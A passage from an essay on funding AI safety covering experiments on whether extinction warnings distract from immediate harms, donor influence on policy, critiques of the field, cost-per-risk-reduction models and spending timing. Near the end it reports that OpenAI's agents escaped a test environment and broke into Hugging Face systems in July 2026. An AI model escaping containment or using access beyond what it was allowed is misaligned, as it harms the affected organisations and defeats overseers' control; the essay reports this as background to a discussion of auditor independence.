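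Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of this argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024 (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

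Participants then rated AI's ability to cause each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

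| Experiment | What participants rated | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI's ability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Third | AI's ability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | AI's ability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Second | Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
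| Third | Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Second | Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential warnings distracted people, these changes should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce that fall, and its results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

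But people can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of fraud, whereas a regulator who assigns ten inspectors to the most powerful models can't also assign them to hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against the claim that existential risk distracts individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. The experiments also used only five headlines, which is little compared with years of news coverage.

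The evidence about institutions is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This doesn't settle the matter, since that attention might have grown even more without such talk. Autumn 2026 is a better test because warnings of extinction were unusually prominent then. Officials still acted on present harms that autumn. In October, for example, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026).

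Philanthropy for existential safety has probably taken very little money from AI ethics research. Coefficient Giving's other causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so a dollar it withheld from existential safety would be more likely to go to mosquito nets than to an audit of hiring software.

Some work also serves both purposes. A method that detects when a model is deceiving its user would help against fraud today and against a more dangerous system later. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues, partly for this reason, that the field shouldn't draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. Campaigners have a practical reason to agree, because Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships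 or mental health.

Where the two kinds of work compete, the choice depends on values as well as facts. At a 5% risk of extinction, a count of expected deaths favours existential safety by a wide margin. Someone who thinks people must first repair the harm they have caused doesn't have to decide by that count, however high the risk is. But that duty falls mainly on the companies that cause the harm and the governments that regulate them, so it gives a private donor much less reason to avoid existential safety.

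### Political influence

Donors who pay for most of a field can shape what officials hear about it. Suppose six organisations advise a senator to support the same bill, and all six depend on one foundation. The senator appears to be getting six independent opinions, but the foundation decided which groups could afford to offer one. That would be a problem for democracy even if the bill were wise and the risk were high.

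The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has done the most to document this network. According to Fortune (2025), she found hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or even a moratorium on advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. At that time, she estimated their combined spending on existential risk at more than $1 billion.

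Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 totals $2.879 billion, of which about 71%, or $2 billion, is Coefficient's. The total combines past grants with projected and committed ones, so it overstates what donors have spent. Coefficient also pays for research and training, so the total doesn't measure lobbying alone. About a third of Coefficient's AI giving in 2025 was for technical safety. The map is better evidence that funding is concentrated than of the size of the political effort. Manifund's tally also shows this concentration, with Coefficient providing more than half of the money expected this year.

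The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger estimate. It claims that a tight network of donors has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. 80,000 Hours guesses that donors had spent less than $5 billion on AI safety in total by mid-2026, so the $5.9 billion figure is either too high or includes other causes. The group also counts more than $611 million in political donations, almost all to Democrats. Much of this may be unrelated to AI, since Moskovitz was already giving Democrats tens of millions of dollars in 2016, when AI was hardly an election issue.

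David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The evidence is against this claim. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, including those who had read no headlines, thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. If a campaign about extinction had created their distrust, one would expect extinction to worry them most.

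Officials' attacks on effective altruism don't seem to have reduced public concern about AI. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes a September 2026 post from an account linked to the US Department of War, which said the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since this campaign began. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

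AI companies and their allies spend money on politics too. Leading the Future, which opposes most AI regulation, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026, it and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left, which together is less than half the launch figure. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. Pledges are therefore a poor guide to spending on this side as well.

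Groups that favour regulation have raised substantial sums of their own. Hashim and Irwin list $4 million in spending by Tomorrow Together, $3 million from Public First to help one congressional candidate, and $1.65 million in new donations to Guardrails Alliance, all announced within a few days. Some of this money also comes from the AI industry. Anthropic backs Public First, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the group $1 million in July, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

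Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion is about a hundred times Leading the Future's $28.4 million, but that ratio overstates safety donors' relative power. Her figure includes research and grants that nobody has made yet, while the other covers a single election campaign and leaves out the companies' own lobbyists. Election spending is a fairer comparison, and neither side spends far more on elections than the other.

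Money doesn't reliably buy policy either. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. He lost, but the winner later supported "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If this shows that the industry's money has little effect on policy, money from safety donors may have little effect too.

Concentrated funding remains a fair objection. More independent donors would address it, as would a rule requiring policy groups to disclose their funders. Shrinking the field would not, because halving every budget would leave Coefficient with the same share of the funding. Coefficient itself has asked for more funders.

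### Doubt about the method

The blogger Venkatesh Rao, who has many friends in the movement, finds its aims mostly reasonable but worries about how its members think. His *EA Safety* (2026) describes an "EA formation" that extends through philanthropy, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. Rao argues that people in this formation are good at expressing doubt within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. In his view, they will lower a probability from 80% to 60% but seldom ask whether probabilities are the right tool, which futures matter, or who is entitled to set priorities for everyone else.

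Estimates of cost per life saved are open to Rao's criticism. An analyst can vary the assumed extinction risk from 0.015% to 25% without asking whether expected deaths are the right measure. The criticism would still apply if the risk were proven to be high, because it concerns who decides and by what method.

Rao's argument doesn't show that existential safety gets too much money, though, because people from other moral traditions might give it more. Someone who rejects expected values may still believe that no company has the right to expose everyone on Earth to a risk of death without asking them, and may want far stricter controls than a cost-benefit analysis would support. The argument is a good reason for funders to employ people who think differently, but funders can't infer from it what those people would conclude.

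Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the movement's origins in seven overlapping philosophies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they labelled TESCREAL in 2023. This history may explain why the field studies some dangers and ignores others, but it can't show that a danger is imaginary. The AI researchers who gave a median risk of 5% were also a broad sample of published authors, not members of a movement.

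### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction, also think the field prepares for the wrong future. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. A new technique has little effect on society until companies turn it into products, people use them and organisations change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect the large effects to take decades. People would stay in charge throughout, and more and more jobs would consist of controlling AI.

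If they are right, AI can be kept under control without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough, and a field that spends heavily on both is wasting much of its effort. They would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, a hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is protected whether criminals, careless engineers or a rogue AI system caused the failure.

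They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a stronger argument against a ban or a long pause than against research. If AI is normal, studying how models deceive their overseers may be a poor use of money, but it does little harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, concede more to people who expect rapid change. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that enough intelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and call resilience the most neglected part. The essay announces their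 new research organisation, which plans to work on resilience, so, like AI safety groups, they have an interest in calling their own subject neglected.

Most of this dispute is about facts. Slow adoption limits what AI does in hospitals and law firms, but it offers less protection against misuse, because a criminal doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it. If AI can take over that research, its abilities could advance a long way while the rest of the economy is still adapting.

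Evidence on automated research is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended questions. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and its performance on tasks that a computer can check. Chen and colleagues' results fit that pattern, since their agents beat people at correcting measurable faults. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless said in October that AI able to build its own successors was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier guess.

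A donor doesn't have to settle the dispute before giving money. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if advanced AI is hard to control and 1% if AI is a normal technology. Suppose also that $100 million has these effects:

| Use of $100 million | Share of the risk removed if AI is hard to control | Share removed if AI is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.1% | none |
| Resilience | 0.05% | 0.2% |

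With these illustrative figures, alignment research does more good if the chance that AI is hard to control is above 29%. A donor who leans towards the normal view and puts that chance at 40% should still choose alignment, because more is at stake if she is wrong. But if resilience is so neglected that the same money achieves four times as much there, resilience is the better choice at any probability.

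So whether resilience is neglected may matter more to donors than whether AI is a normal technology. Measuring how neglected it is would be worthwhile but difficult, because banks, hospitals and software companies pay for much of this work for ordinary commercial reasons. If resilience did prove to be neglected, that would be an argument for a larger AI safety field, with a smaller share for existential safety, since preparing society for severe harm from AI is part of the field's work.

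### Global health and animal welfare

Some critics of existential safety funding accept the field's risk estimates but think other causes deserve the money more. At $3,000 per life, the $1 billion that Coefficient plans to give to AI work this year would save about 333,000 children from malaria, if the cost per life didn't rise with spending. Researchers have also tested mosquito nets in randomised trials, but nobody can show that a given alignment project has saved anyone.

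It is less clear that existential safety has taken this money from other causes. In July 2026 Coefficient announced that it was raising its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommended programmes to $1 billion, as much as it plans to give to AI. New donors whose wealth comes from AI companies may increase giving to every cause. People are harder to share than money, because a talented manager who joins a safety group can't also run a malaria programme. 80,000 Hours, which used to steer readers towards many problems, now concentrates on AI.

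Some people in AI safety go further and say that advanced AI will soon make work on other causes pointless. They give three reasons, none of which supports so strong a conclusion.

The prospect that well-behaved AI will cure malaria and replace factory farms doesn't justify neglecting those problems now. A cure in 2032 won't help a child who dies next year, and a treated net protects a family for only about three years, so most of its benefit comes before even an early cure. Inventing cheap meat substitutes wouldn't make people eat them or persuade legislators to stop protecting farmers, and AI might instead make factory farming more profitable. By the same reasoning, AI will presumably solve alignment too, but AI safety researchers generally don't take that as a reason to stop working on it.

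The possibility that everyone may soon die is a weak reason not to buy malaria nets. Even if there were a 25% chance that everyone would die immediately after a donor paid for the nets, the expected cost of saving a life would rise only from $3,000 to $4,000.

The last argument is that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be useless. That is a good reason to avoid projects that take twenty years to produce results, but it applies to AI policy as well. Some work on other problems even becomes more valuable. For example, if AI gives more people the knowledge to make a biological weapon, restricting access to the ingredients matters more.

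AI safety can be a better use of money than other causes even if AI risk barely reduces the value of those causes. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as assumed earlier, AI safety would be expected to save far more lives per dollar than bed nets at a risk of 5%, and slightly fewer at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. For donors who only want to save as many human lives as possible, the disagreement is therefore about facts, and a high enough risk would settle it in favor of AI safety, as long as safety work reduces that risk.

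Donors who care about animals object for a different reason, which is that counting human deaths leaves out the tens of billions of animals that farms raise each year. They can't simply count animals as further victims of extinction, because human survival could also prolong factory farming. Evidence about AI won't settle how much an animal's suffering matters, because that is a question of values.

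People who agree on every number can also disagree because they have different attitudes to risk. If $1 billion removes 1% of a 5% risk, it has about a 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing extinction and otherwise makes no difference. That saves 4 million lives on average, twelve times as many as the nets would. Some donors would still choose the 333,000 lives that they can be almost sure of saving. An AI safety donor can reply that this choice puts the giver's wish to have made a difference ahead of the expected number of lives saved. But a donor who prefers near-certainty isn't making a mistake about AI. Even if the risk were 25%, the chance of preventing extinction would be only 1 in 400, and she might well still choose the nets.

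## How funders act on these estimates

Many AI safety donors begin with someone else's ranking of the world's problems. After choosing the field, donors still have to decide how much to give, which parts of it to support and how soon to spend the money.

### From a ranking to a budget

80,000 Hours ranks three problems almost equally at the top of its list: losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank lower. Climate change is lower partly because it already receives more funding. 80,000 Hours estimates that it attracts $6 billion to $10 billion a year in philanthropy and about $1.6 trillion in finance of all kinds, compared with $1 billion in philanthropy for preventing pandemics. 80,000 Hours also expects climate change to do enormous damage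 without ending civilisation.

80,000 Hours ranks problems for people choosing careers, and tells them that an excellent opening on a lower-ranked problem beats a mediocre one on the top problem. The ranking is less useful to a funder because it doesn't show how to divide a budget. 80,000 Hours counts about 1,000 people researching alignment and control, but only tens focused on AI-enabled concentration of power. If the second number is 30, and the two problems are equally important and tractable, the next person does about 33 times as much good on concentration of power. Yet the two problems are almost tied in the ranking. Either 80,000 Hours thinks concentration of power is much less important or tractable, or its method is too coarse to separate problems that differ by a factor of 30.

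Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. It reports biosecurity separately, so the $1 billion seems to be for AI only. This supports the higher estimate of about $1.6 billion for the whole field in 2026.

Coefficient says it will keep growing as long as it finds projects worth backing, and that staff time is the main limit. It doesn't claim to have worked out how large the field should be. Its belief that AI safety is neglected therefore affects how hard it searches for projects and how many people it hires to search, while the budget depends on how many projects they approve. Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder, so the fact that both organisations put AI risk first is weaker evidence for a donor than two independent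 opinions would be.

### Grants two to five times as good

Coefficient claims that outside donors who follow its recommendations can get two to five times as much for their money as Good Ventures gets from its marginal AI safety grants, the weakest it still makes. This could be true if Good Ventures does not fund some strong projects for reasons that have little to do with their quality.

*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* lists several such gaps. A foundation can't contribute to political campaigns, and more than 20 think tanks outside the United States may not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Coefficient adds that European policy groups benefit from recognisably European donors, and that it has blind spots others can correct.

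Matching can add to the value of an outside donation. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can release about another dollar from Good Ventures. That sounds like a doubling, but Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose a group does *v* times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. Moving a dollar there from the marginal grant gains *v* − 1, so:

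*value of the outside dollar = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1*

The outside dollar is worth three marginal dollars if the group is twice as good as the marginal grant, but the match adds no value if the group is only as good as the marginal grant.

Coefficient also had an incentive to make the claim, which appeared in an article asking people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. The article didn't include the calculations. Even honest estimates would tend to be too high, because anyone who picks the most promising of many uncertain projects will pick some whose value was overestimated. But the claim is slightly embarrassing for Coefficient, since it means that its main partner passes over better grants than some of those it makes.

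The figure dates from October 2025, and Coefficient's AI spending has more than doubled since. The ratio may have risen if Good Ventures has accepted weaker projects to spend more, but it has fallen if new donors have already filled the best gaps. One of Coefficient's supporting arguments has weakened. Coefficient pointed out that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. With $1.6 billion going to AI safety, climate philanthropy is six to nine times as large, assuming climate giving has not changed.

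Before accepting a recommendation, a donor should ask why Good Ventures isn't paying for the project itself. A legal restriction is a much better answer than doubts about the research plan.

### The price of a 0.01-point cut in risk

Some funders compare projects by their cost per 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, Linch Zhang (2021) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much a funder should be willing to pay for a reduction of that size.

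Any price set on reducing existential risk limits how much is worth spending on each danger. Zhang used Toby Ord's estimates of the existential risks this century, which are about one in a million for asteroids, one in a thousand for climate change, and one in ten for AI. At $100 million per 0.01 percentage points, eliminating the risk would be worth $1 million for asteroids, $1 billion for climate change, and $100 billion for AI.

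Zhang would fund projects that reliably achieved a 0.01-point cut for $100 million, and would lean towards paying $300 million if it were urgent. At $1 billion, he leaned against funding the work immediately but thought it deserved research and seed money. He started from the price of one project, which he wouldn't name, that people had recently come to think worth funding. He then adjusted that price for his own optimism and for the money he expected to arrive.

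Other people's answers differed by a factor of several thousand. Sempere reviewed many of them in earlier work for the charity evaluator SoGive and added his own, as he describes in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026).

| Price per 0.01 points | How somebody arrived at it |
|---|---|
| $5.4 million | Sempere divided all the money available for reducing existential risk by all the remaining risk |
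| $34 million to $340 million | A reader assumed that the Long-Term Future Fund does 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Zhang's judgement of the grants on offer |
| $3.5 billion | Another reader valued 700,000 lives, 0.01% of 7 billion people, at $5,000 each |
| $20 billion | Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy valued saving the world at $200 trillion |

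Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions. The $3.5 billion is the most a donor should pay before a global health charity becomes the better choice, but she should expect to pay less if cheaper projects exist. Sempere uses headphones as an example. He thought a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could get an excellent pair for under $500. He suspects that confusing value with price has led people to overvalue existential risk projects.

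In 2022 Zhang added a note calling his figures off-the-cuff and "very not robust". He worried that others would build on them and then seem to confirm them. Sempere reports that Thomas Kwa had already done something similar, working backwards from Zhang's estimate to price many other projects.

### One grant, with the effect varied tenfold

Suppose a funder is considering a $10 million grant to an alignment team. Nobody can picture one team's effect on the risk of extinction, so Sempere suggests starting with the whole field. Assume donors have spent $5 billion so far, the high end of 80,000 Hours' guess, and that this has lowered existential risk by half a percentage point. Assume too that benefits grow with the square root of spending and that the team is typical.

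1. Half a point is 50 cuts of 0.01 points, so each has cost $100 million on average.
2. Under the square root, the next dollar does half as much good as the average dollar, so the next cut costs $200 million.
3. A $10 million grant therefore buys a twentieth of a cut, which is 0.0005 points, or one chance in 200,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

The table varies that effect tenfold in each direction. The cost per life assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people.

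| Chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe | Cost per 0.01 points | Cost per life | Zhang's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $20 million | $25 | Fund it |
| 1 in 200,000 | $200 million | $250 | Fund it if urgent |
| 1 in 2 million | $2 billion | $2,500 | Lean against |

A donor choosing between this team and the malaria charity, at $3,000 per life, should pick the team in every row, though the margin is small in the last. A funder trying to spend a limited AI safety budget well would reach opposite conclusions from the top and bottom rows. Those rows differ only in the assumed effect of past work, which nobody can measure. Sempere used a range of 0.01 to 2 points for that effect, added ranges for headcount, pay and career length, and estimated a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per 0.01 points.

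A funder can't decide a grant on a single estimate of this sort. Such estimates work better for comparing two alignment teams, because the guess about the field's record affects both equally and the funder only has to judge which team is better than average. Sempere recommends estimating more immediate results, such as research insights or contact with policymakers, and checking for obvious failures, such as an organisation that does nothing or wastes most of its money. He says grant evaluators more often rely on expert intuition.

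### Well funded on average, neglected in parts

Some kinds of work can also get almost nothing even when total funding is large. In 2025 the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects in AI safety. According to the summary of his report, which mentions 34 areas and 77 organisations, getting safety policies adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates three to one.

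These figures are rough. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure how funding is split between research and advocacy. He had three months and looked closely only at advocacy about existential risk and at making advanced AI go well for animals. All four of his top project ideas come from those two areas.

Dickens's argument for advocacy doesn't need precise figures, though. Policy research achieves little until governments act on it, and he thinks AI may become dangerous before researchers agree on ideal rules. But a ratio of three to one doesn't prove a shortage of advocates, since one advocate can present the work of many researchers. Better evidence would be finished proposals that nobody has had time to draft as law, or requests from officials for briefings that no group can give.

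The law is one reason to expect a funding gap, since research groups can take money from any foundation while campaigns depend on individuals. Some donor advisers say that research now has plenty of money while lobbying groups struggle to raise it. The large political donations of autumn 2026 make this less true of elections, but they may not have helped with the slower work Dickens wanted, such as writing legislation and talking to officials.

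Funders may also avoid advocacy because they think it does harm. Dickens admits that some people he respects expect it to backfire by default. He has studied peaceful protests and replies that they tend to increase public support, from which he infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to do worse. This evidence is indirect, since a clumsy meeting could lose a senator's support without affecting public opinion.

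He guesses there is a 20% chance that AI aligned with human wishes would still be bad for animals, and notes that work on this problem receives much less than 20% of AI safety funding. Dividing money in proportion to risk is a poor rule because it ignores how much difference the money would make. But so little money goes to this work that a few small grants could be enough to find out whether AI companies will consider animal welfare when they train and test models.

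In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wants more people to work on AI welfare (whether AI systems can be harmed and what people would owe them), the character companies give their models, AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion and the governance of space. He thinks someone entering one of these areas will generally do more good than one more technical safety researcher. Technical research has many training programmes and some starting pay packages of around $1 million a year, while several of his areas have almost no route in.

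MacAskill says that people who think an AI takeover is much more likely than he does agree, to varying degrees, that the other areas are important. This is his answer to the objection that a takeover is very likely and nothing else matters if it happens. His main reservation is that these areas have few organisations to join, so he expects most interested people to do something else for now and move later. He compares the situation with work on AI takeover around 2014.

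So a funder who accepts his argument can't simply move $100 million into AI welfare. Some money is already available, as Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that lists AI welfare among its priorities, was planning to give about $100 million this year, according to Manifund's mid-year tally. Early grants probably need to pay for a few researchers and a training programme, which costs little but takes a lot of a grantmaker's time.

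The same problem affects more conventional work. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project, again mainly for lack of promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. The largest funder already wants to fill these gaps, so increasing its budget would do little until somebody offers to run the projects.

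### Spending now or later

A funder can invest its money and give away a larger sum later, but dangerous AI may arrive first. Suppose unspent money grows by 8.5% a year, and each year there is a 15% chance that spending it will come too late to help. A dollar held for a year is then worth 1.085 × 0.85, or 92 cents, on average. If the yearly chance is 5%, the dollar is worth $1.03. At this growth rate, waiting is better than spending now only if the yearly chance is below about 8%.

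In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) added diminishing returns, among other things. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for AI risk. Each year it spends some on research and on influence over AI development, and saves the rest. The chance that human-level AI goes well depends on how much research and influence has built up by the time it arrives. The relationship is S-shaped, so early efforts achieve little, later ones help a great deal, and the benefits eventually level off.

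| Input | Best guess in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Money committed to AI risk | $4 billion |
| Yearly growth of that money | 20%, falling to 8.5% |
| Effect of doubling a year's spending | 23% more progress in research, 15% more in influence |
| Time for influence to fade by half | 2.8 years |
| Yearly discount, mainly for other catastrophes | 2% |
| Median date for human-level AI | 2030, 2040 or 2050 |

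With these inputs, the funder should have spent between 5% and 35% of its capital each year in the 2020s, depending on the date and on how hard safety is. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3% at most. With a median date of 2030, the best rate was about 25% if safety was easy and 35% if it was hard. With a median date of 2050, it was about 15% if safety was easy and 5% if it was hard. When safety is hard, a funder with decades to spare does better to save until it can afford the steep part of the curve, but a funder with a near deadline has no time to save.

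The range is less reliable than it looks. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". The model largely leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. The $4 billion came from assuming that roughly 15% of the wealth available to effective altruism was for AI risk. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommended spending never exceeded 5% a year, even with short AI timelines.

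A later paper, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), estimates how much a funder gains by changing its spending plan after learning that it had the timeline wrong. A funder that was nearly certain of a medium timeline and learns that the timeline is short raises its expected success by 40%. A funder that makes the opposite discovery gains only 20%. On Cook's inputs, planning for too much time is therefore worse than planning for too little, which is a reason to spend faster when unsure.

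The new money of 2026 strengthens the case for spending soon. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with ten times as much capital should spend a much larger share of it each year, and its expected success rises from 0.32 to 0.67. Berger assumes that new donors will give away 10% of their assets a year, which is within the model's range, but the 1 to 1.5% that Reich reported for earlier booms is below it.

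The model assumes a single funder, but a donor today has to consider what other donors will do. If others will double the field's total spending within two years, and returns are logarithmic, a dollar given then will do half as much good as one given now. A donor who waits would need investments that grow 41% a year to make up the difference. Coefficient gives a related reason for moving quickly. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it wants them to grow before the new donors arrive, and it believes money received today is worth more than money received in two years.

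More money also justifies paying more for each cut in risk. Sempere's method divides the money by the risk, so $4 billion and a 5% risk allow $8 million per 0.01 percentage points. Adding $20 billion, a twentieth of the AI wealth Berger described, would raise that to $48 million. Some projects that were too expensive in 2022 should now get funded, provided the money arrives.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

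In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research's chief scientist, who spent six days at the company with two researchers from METR. Redwood depends on donations. Coefficient awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended over $70 million more.

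Coefficient's money has come mostly from a Facebook fortune. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the next wave of funding will come from shares in the companies that AI safety nonprofits investigate, so a fall in those shares would cut the budget for checking on AI when the checks mattered most. If half of the field's money came from AI shares and those shares lost half their value, the field would lose a quarter of its income.

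Whether the need would rise at the same time depends on why the shares fell. If AI progress had stalled, safety work would be less urgent and a smaller budget would do less damage. Shares in AI companies would then be a sensible holding for an AI safety donor, since they gain most when progress is fast and safety work is most urgent. But the shares could also fall because of a serious accident or a price war, while the technology kept improving. A donor can protect grantees from such a fall by selling some shares early and keeping several years of grants in cash.

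Independence is harder to protect. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes how effective altruism sent people into AI companies, where they became rich, and how their donations now go to the organisations that evaluate those companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, concludes that the movement has grown too close to the companies and that other people should take the lead. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges more broadly that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

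Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Funds that they back, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for about 70% of the giving in Manifund's 2026 tally. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but acknowledged that its interests overlap substantially with the OpenAI Foundation's.

Donors who own shares in AI companies may still support restricting the industry. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, which could all cost Anthropic money. But he is one investor, and most of the new donors will be employees. People who thought Anthropic's strategy was reckless are less likely to have worked there long enough to get rich, so its staff may sincerely prefer technical research to campaigns for a pause. Their donations could then shift the field toward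 technical research even if no one pressures grantees.

Adding donors won't correct this if they all come from the same company. A group with five donors who each give 20% of its funding is poorly protected if all five own Anthropic stock and share the company's view of the problem. For work such as auditing Anthropic's models, Anthropic employees could give through a fund that chooses grantees without consulting them and commits the money for several years. An auditor could then publish a damaging report without worrying about offending a donor.
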